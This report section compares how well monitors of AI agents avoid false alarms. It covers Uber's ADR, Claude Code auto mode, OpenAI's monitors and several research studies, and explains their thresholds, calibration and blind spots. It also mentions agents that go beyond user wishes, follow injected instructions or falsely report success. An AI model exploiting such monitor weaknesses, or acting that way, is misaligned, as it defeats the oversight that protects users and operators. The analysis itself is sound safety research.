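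## What false-alarm rates have monitors of AI agents achieved?

Uber, Anthropic and OpenAI have published results from monitors that check AI agents in everyday use. Of the three, only Anthropic gives a false-alarm rate for real traffic, measured per tool call. Researchers have measured more false-alarm rates in controlled tests, but mostly at targets of 5% or 10%, which are 500 to 1,000 times the 1 in 10,000 that the company in the worked example needs.

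### Alerts that go to a person

*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Uber uses to monitor the coding agents on its employees' laptops. Once an hour, a program reads the agents' logs and rebuilds each session, including the user's request and the agent's reasoning. One language model screens every session and passes doubtful ones to a second, which can look up the source code of the tools involved, known attack methods and company policy. Sessions that still look suspicious go to a human analyst.

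The system covers more than 10,000 sessions a day at Uber, roughly all the company has. Analysts judged 34% of its alerts to be real, 17% to be real but harmless, and 49% to be false. The harmless alerts came mainly from Uber's own security staff testing its defences, as with the hired testers at the supercomputing centre. Precision is 51% if the harmless alerts count as correct and 34% if they don't.

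Most of the real alerts concerned exposed credentials, such as access keys. Li and colleagues say that such leaks happen fairly often, while other attacks are extremely rare. Either figure is therefore less remarkable than it would be if harm occurred in only one session in 10,000, and precision could be much lower for the other attacks.

Li and colleagues don't report how many alerts the system raised, so nobody outside Uber can work out its false-alarm rate. If it raised 100 alerts a day, 49 of them would be false, a rate of about 0.5%. With ten alerts a day, the rate would be about 0.05%.

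The false alarms came mostly from sessions with a lot of context, such as the analysis of a large codebase. Large legitimate jobs like these make agent activity heavy-tailed, and they seem to cause false alarms even for a monitor that reads content instead of adding up counts.

On a benchmark of 302 tasks, the same system raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks and caught 28 of 42 malicious ones. Three other detectors wrongly flagged between 30 and 40 of the harmless tasks. Zero false alarms on 260 tasks is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 1.1%, which at 10,000 sessions per day would mean about 115 false alarms daily.

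Li and colleagues also used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents read text that contains hostile instructions. The system flagged 3 of 55 harmless tasks (5.5%) and caught all 38 attacks. Its precision was 93%, but about four in ten tasks were attacks. If one session in 10,000 were an attack, the same error rates would give a precision of 0.2%.

OpenAI also sends alerts to people. According to IT Brief UK, a trade publication, the company monitored tens of millions of internal coding-agent runs over five months. About 1,000 runs raised an alert of moderate severity, or roughly seven a day, many of them because staff were deliberately provoking the agents. No real run reached the highest level, which covers serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming.

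Even if the total was only 20 million, at most one run in 20,000 raised a moderate alert. The false-alarm rate for these alerts can't be higher than that, because only some of them are false. OpenAI's monitor therefore appears to meet the company's target of 1 in 10,000, at least at this severity.

But any monitor can reach a low false-alarm rate by raising few alerts, and there is little evidence on how much this one misses. OpenAI says the monitor flagged everything that employees reported separately. Employees can report only what they notice, so this doesn't test the monitor on well-hidden misbehaviour.

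### Blocks that usually cost a retry

Anthropic can accept far more false alarms in Claude Code's auto mode than a team with a review queue can, because a false block usually only means the agent has to retry.

Auto mode lets some calls through without a check, such as file reads and edits inside the project folder. A language model checks the rest in two stages. It first decides quickly whether to allow or block the call, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it chooses to block, it reviews the same material again and reasons before it decides.

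| Test | Error | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut false blocks by a factor of about 20 but let more dangerous actions through. Neither stage compares a score with a numerical threshold. Instead, the wording of the instruction sets how readily each stage flags an action, so Anthropic could only measure the 0.4% rate afterwards, without a statistical guarantee in advance.

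The 0.4% represents about 40 calls, which puts the true rate for this traffic between roughly 0.3% and 0.5%. The 17% is much less certain because it comes from about nine missed actions. The true share could be from 8% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, asking an agent to clean up a proposed code change does not clearly authorise it to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

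At a false-block rate of 0.4% per call, a session with 100 checked calls has about a 33% chance of at least one false block if the errors are independent. If the company checked a million calls a day, it would get about 4,000 false blocks. That is too many for people to review, but an agent can keep working when one call in every few hundred is wrongly blocked.

False blocks can still interrupt very long sessions, because auto mode stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. A legitimate run with 5,000 checked calls would average 20 false blocks, so this limit mostly affects the largest jobs.

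Anthropic's August 2026 post has newer figures for missed actions but none for false blocks. In a study, auto mode blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands. The classifier's miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked it and Anthropic strengthened it. Those changes may also have altered the false-block rate, so the earlier 0.4% may no longer apply.

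The post also reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, an Anthropic customer, included a block. False blocks alone could explain this figure, because at a false-block rate of 0.4% per call, a session with 26 checked calls has a 10% chance of at least one. Anthropic takes the figure as evidence that auto mode does useful work without slowing legitimate tasks, but only a review of the blocked calls could show how many blocks were correct.

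The planted-command study is more informative about how people review an agent's requests. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent that asked permission for its actions, and replaced one harmless request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

A permission request for a harmless command is much like a false alarm, so the drop supports Axelsson's view that people stop trusting an alarm that is usually false. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and developers may be more careful with their own code.

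### Why nobody can rank these systems

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar monitor called Auto-review. Codex works inside a sandbox, an isolated environment, and Auto-review decides whether an action may go outside it. OpenAI compared Auto-review's decisions with those of users on internal traffic from March 2026. Auto-review approved 99.1% of the actions that needed to leave the sandbox. The approval rate was 99.93% when including actions that stayed inside.

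The refusal rate is therefore 0.9% or 0.07%, depending on the denominator. The second figure is 13 times lower only because most of the actions it counts never needed approval. Anthropic's figure is ambiguous in the same way, because it is unclear from its article whether the 10,000 tool calls included ones that skip the classifier.

A refusal also isn't necessarily a mistake. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' actions and records how often it blocks them. The paper warns that these block rates are not false-positive rates, which require labelled examples or independent review. A user's approval is a poor label if users approve dangerous commands as readily as the testers did.

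| Monitor | Published figure | Counted against | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's ADR | 49% | alerts | share of alerts that are false |
| Claude Code auto mode | 0.4% | tool calls | false-alarm rate |
| OpenAI's internal monitor | about 1,000 in tens of millions | agent runs | moderate alerts, true or false |
| Codex Auto-review | 0.9% | actions that leave the sandbox | refusals, right or wrong |

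Uber's 49% and auto mode's 0.4% are not directly comparable, so they don't show that auto mode is over 100 times as accurate as Uber's monitor. Calculating a false-alarm rate from the 49% would require the number of alerts, which Uber has not published. Converting the 0.4% into a rate per session would require knowing the number of checked calls in each session and how much errors cluster.

Even in a common unit, these rates would be hard to compare because the monitors detect different things. A credential in a prompt is easier to recognise than an agent that oversteps its instructions. OpenAI's count leaves out minor incidents, while auto mode has to decide on each checked call before the call runs. A fair comparison would require running all the monitors on the same labelled sessions.

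### Good scores, useless thresholds

Controlled tests avoid some of these problems because researchers know which runs went wrong. Most of these tests first report how well a monitor's scores separate harmful cases from harmless ones, usually as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

AUROC gives every harmless session the same weight, but an alarm threshold depends only on the few that score highest. Suppose 8% of harmless sessions score above every harmful one and the rest score below every harmful one. The AUROC is 0.92, yet the monitor catches nothing at any false-alarm rate under 8%. At the company's target of 1 in 10,000, even a monitor with an AUROC of 0.9998 could catch nothing.

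Gao tested a monitor on an agent working on AgentDojo tasks. After the agent read a tool result containing a hostile instruction, a small classifier scored its internal activations to predict whether it would obey. Gao ran each case ten times and counted a false alarm if the monitor flagged any safe attempt. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but when set to a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once.

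The table also includes monitors for other tasks. Gao set every threshold to be 95% sure of meeting its target, so actual rates should usually fall well below it.

| Task | AUROC | False alarms at 5% setting | Caught | False alarms at 10% setting | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting high-stakes requests | 0.96 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| Predicting refusals | 0.93 | 2.4% | 72% | 9.1% | 78% |
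| AgentDojo, averaged activations | 0.92 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| AgentDojo, last activation | 0.80 | 0% | 5% | 19% | 53% |
| Web tasks | 0.87 | no threshold | – | no threshold | – |

The web tasks have no threshold because Gao's 23 harmless calibration cases were too few to set one. The monitors in the first two rows worked reasonably well, and adding activations to a text-based monitor helped it catch more at the 5% setting. Activation monitors can therefore be useful, but the useless one could not have been identified from its AUROC.

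Part of the gap on AgentDojo arises because the 0.92 was measured on single attempts, while the alarm covers ten attempts at the same case. Each harmless case therefore has ten chances to produce a high score, which raises the threshold. When Gao recalculated with one attempt per case, a text-based monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% setting instead of 2 of 38.

A monitor can also improve at one setting while its AUROC falls. Gao retrained the refusal monitor with a focus on the highest-scoring harmless requests. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting the share of refusals it caught rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. Using the same approach for the 5% setting cut the share caught from 72% to 57%.

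Two monitoring tasks with similar AUROCs can also have very different detection rates. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built a monitor that learns only from healthy runs. At each step it predicts what the agent will do next, measures how far the prediction was off, and adds this surprise to a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − κ),

where z_t is the standardised surprise at step t and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total stays near zero while the agent behaves as expected and climbs when small surprises keep coming. Dubey set the threshold at a percentile of the highest total in each healthy run.

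On one outside collection of agent runs, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.745 and caught 4.8% of failures with a threshold set for 5% false alarms. Flagging 5% of runs at random would catch about as many. On another, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.779 and caught 31% of unsafe runs. Dubey attributes the first result to 61% of the failed runs ending within three steps of the first mistake, before the monitor's total had time to build up. Among failures with at least nine steps left after the first mistake, the monitor caught 51%.

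Some monitors are good enough to prioritise runs for review but not to act without it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies runs in which an agent reports success although the task has failed. A simple text classifier found 72% of these cases by flagging the 10% of runs it scored highest, while the strongest language-model judge in the comparison found 13% by flagging the same share.

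Half of the classifier's flags were false, and its false-alarm rate works out to about 5.4%. The 50% precision depends on false successes being common, at roughly 7% of runs. A company with 10,000 runs a day would have to review 1,000 of them.

Language-model judges can also perform worse than system designers assume. Dubey planned a second check by a judge, assuming it would catch 90% of failures with 2% false alarms. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught 55% with about 5% false alarms. In simulations, the planned system recovered 82% of the failures that constant judging would have found, but this fell to 43% when the measured rates replaced the assumed ones.

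### Thresholds that hold on familiar tasks and fail on new ones

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, trained a monitor to predict from an agent's steps so far whether the run will fail. They used the highest score from each successful calibration run to set a conformal threshold with a 10% false-alarm target, so the guarantee applies to whole runs. They trained separate versions for different warning periods, from failure within three steps to failure at any later point. The ranges below cover those versions.

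| Benchmark | Successful runs for calibration | False alarms (target 10%) | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 136 | 7% to 9% | 51% to 66% |
| SkillsBench (varied tasks) | 301 | 7% to 10% | 55% to 74% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 718 | 11% to 13% | 86% to 100% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 1,111 | about 10% to 11% | 81% to 96% |

This is the closest any of these monitors came to meeting its target false-alarm rate. All the τ²-Bench versions exceeded the target, but they shared the same calibration and test runs, so one unlucky split would affect them all. With 718 successful runs in each set, chance alone would produce rates between about 7% and 13% in 95% of splits.

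The test was favourable because Huang and colleagues split one pool of runs at random. Every task in the calibration and test sets also appeared in the training set, and the same agents produced all the runs. These conditions make exchangeability plausible, but they no longer hold once a company gives its agents new work. Huang and colleagues say they have not measured performance on new tasks or agents.

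Their definition of a harmless run is also questionable. They took 265 τ²-Bench runs that had passed the benchmark's success test and checked them against five shop rules, such as where a refund may go. In 21 of them, or 8%, the agent had broken at least one rule. If a monitor flagged one of these runs, the alarm would count as false under the benchmark, though a shop manager might consider it justified. Such runs can also enter the calibration set and raise the threshold.

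Gao used different tasks for calibration and testing, and the thresholds were less reliable. On AgentDojo, three monitors at the 10% setting raised false alarms on 14 or 15 of 75 harmless cases, a rate of 18.7% to 20%. If calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, 14 or more false alarms would occur by chance only about once in 570 tries. A monitor that used only text and task information did as badly as those that used activations, so the change of tasks is the more likely cause.

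False-alarm rates can also vary by type of task. At the 5% setting, the text-based monitor flagged only 2.7% of harmless cases overall, but both false alarms came from tasks that used Slack, a workplace chat service. Among the harmless Slack cases, the rate was 14%. A team whose agents work mainly in Slack would therefore see a false-alarm rate far above 2.7%.

The worst failure came from changing the agent's model. Dubey collected 2,823 agent runs, using three small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A monitor calibrated on a Qwen model's runs flagged 75% of a Llama model's healthy runs, although the tasks, tools and planted faults were the same. Its AUROC was 0.527, hardly better than guessing.

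Recalibration on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. AUROC depends on the monitor's ranking and not on the threshold, so the improvement came from relearning what healthy steps look like. When Shire and Kim updated language models, their monitor's ranking hardly changed, and a new threshold was enough to restore the false-alarm rate. An operator who changes models should therefore check the ranking first, because no threshold will help if the monitor no longer ranks unhealthy behaviour above healthy behaviour.

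Recalibration also needs enough data. In a later test, Dubey let the agents choose their words more randomly and recalibrated the monitor on healthy runs made with the same setting. With only 25 healthy runs available, the monitor still had a false-alarm rate of 36%. A conformal threshold with 95% confidence would have needed 59 healthy runs even for a false-alarm target of 5%.

### Narrow checks with few false alarms

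Dubey also tried yes-or-no checks, which need no threshold. One recalculates the total in the agent's final answer from the tool results. Another tests whether the agent made every call the task required, and a third tests whether each tool result has a form that the tool can produce.

| Method, on the same runs | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Learned monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 |
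| Recalculated totals | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recalculated totals and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |

Dubey had designed the checks after looking at failures in these runs, so the comparison favours the checks. On 120 new runs, the unchanged checks caught 93% of failures and raised no false alarms on 64 healthy runs. On the Llama model, without recalibration, they caught all 110 failures and raised no false alarms on ten healthy runs.

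The check on the form of tool results provides the strongest evidence on false alarms. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs, which puts the true false-alarm rate below about 0.16% with 95% confidence. At 10,000 sessions a day, there could still be up to about 16 false alarms daily. The check caught 46% of runs with corrupted information, usually within one step, but it missed faults such as an agent drifting from its goal. None of these checks would detect an agent that carries out a harmful action correctly.

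Similarly, Uber's monitor found so many exposed credentials that analysts couldn't review all the alerts, and a credential had often left the company before the alert arrived. Li and colleagues added a filter that blocks prompts containing anything that looks like a password or key before they reach the agent. The filter uses known patterns and a threshold on how random a string of characters looks.

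Across hundreds of thousands of sessions of real traffic, the filter flagged 212 different credentials, of which 206 were real, a precision of 97%. If each of the six mistakes affected one session and there were at least 200,000 sessions, the false-alarm rate was no more than about 1 in 33,000, well within the company's target. The number of credentials the filter missed is unknown. Li and colleagues also note that simple checks fail on attacks that require an understanding of the agent's tools and the company's policies.

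### Little evidence on raw action counts

The monitors at Uber, Anthropic and OpenAI evaluate the meaning of a session's content. The monitors that Gao tested score text or activations, and PrefixGuard produces a probability, which can't have a heavy tail because it is bounded between 0 and 1. These results therefore provide little evidence about thresholds on the amount of data sent or the number of files deleted.

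Dubey's running total has no upper limit, and in real runs it spanned twelve orders of magnitude. The total grows very quickly once an agent starts to fail, so the largest values come from the runs that the monitor should catch and don't show how heavy the tail of healthy runs is.

Huang and colleagues also compared PrefixGuard with simpler methods, one of which is closer to a test on counts. It keeps weighted counts of each kind of action and measures how badly they fit the pattern of successful runs. With a conformal threshold set for 10% false alarms, it caught every failed run on three of the four benchmarks. But on average only 4% to 8% of the run was left when the alarm came, which was too late to prevent much.

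The shape of the tail hardly matters at false-alarm targets of 5% or 10%, but it does at 1 in 10,000. None of these studies tests a z-score, GPD or conformal threshold at a target that low. Uber's monitor covers enough traffic for such a test in about ten days, but Uber would have to record a numerical score for every session, including those that raise no alert, and have analysts check every alarm.
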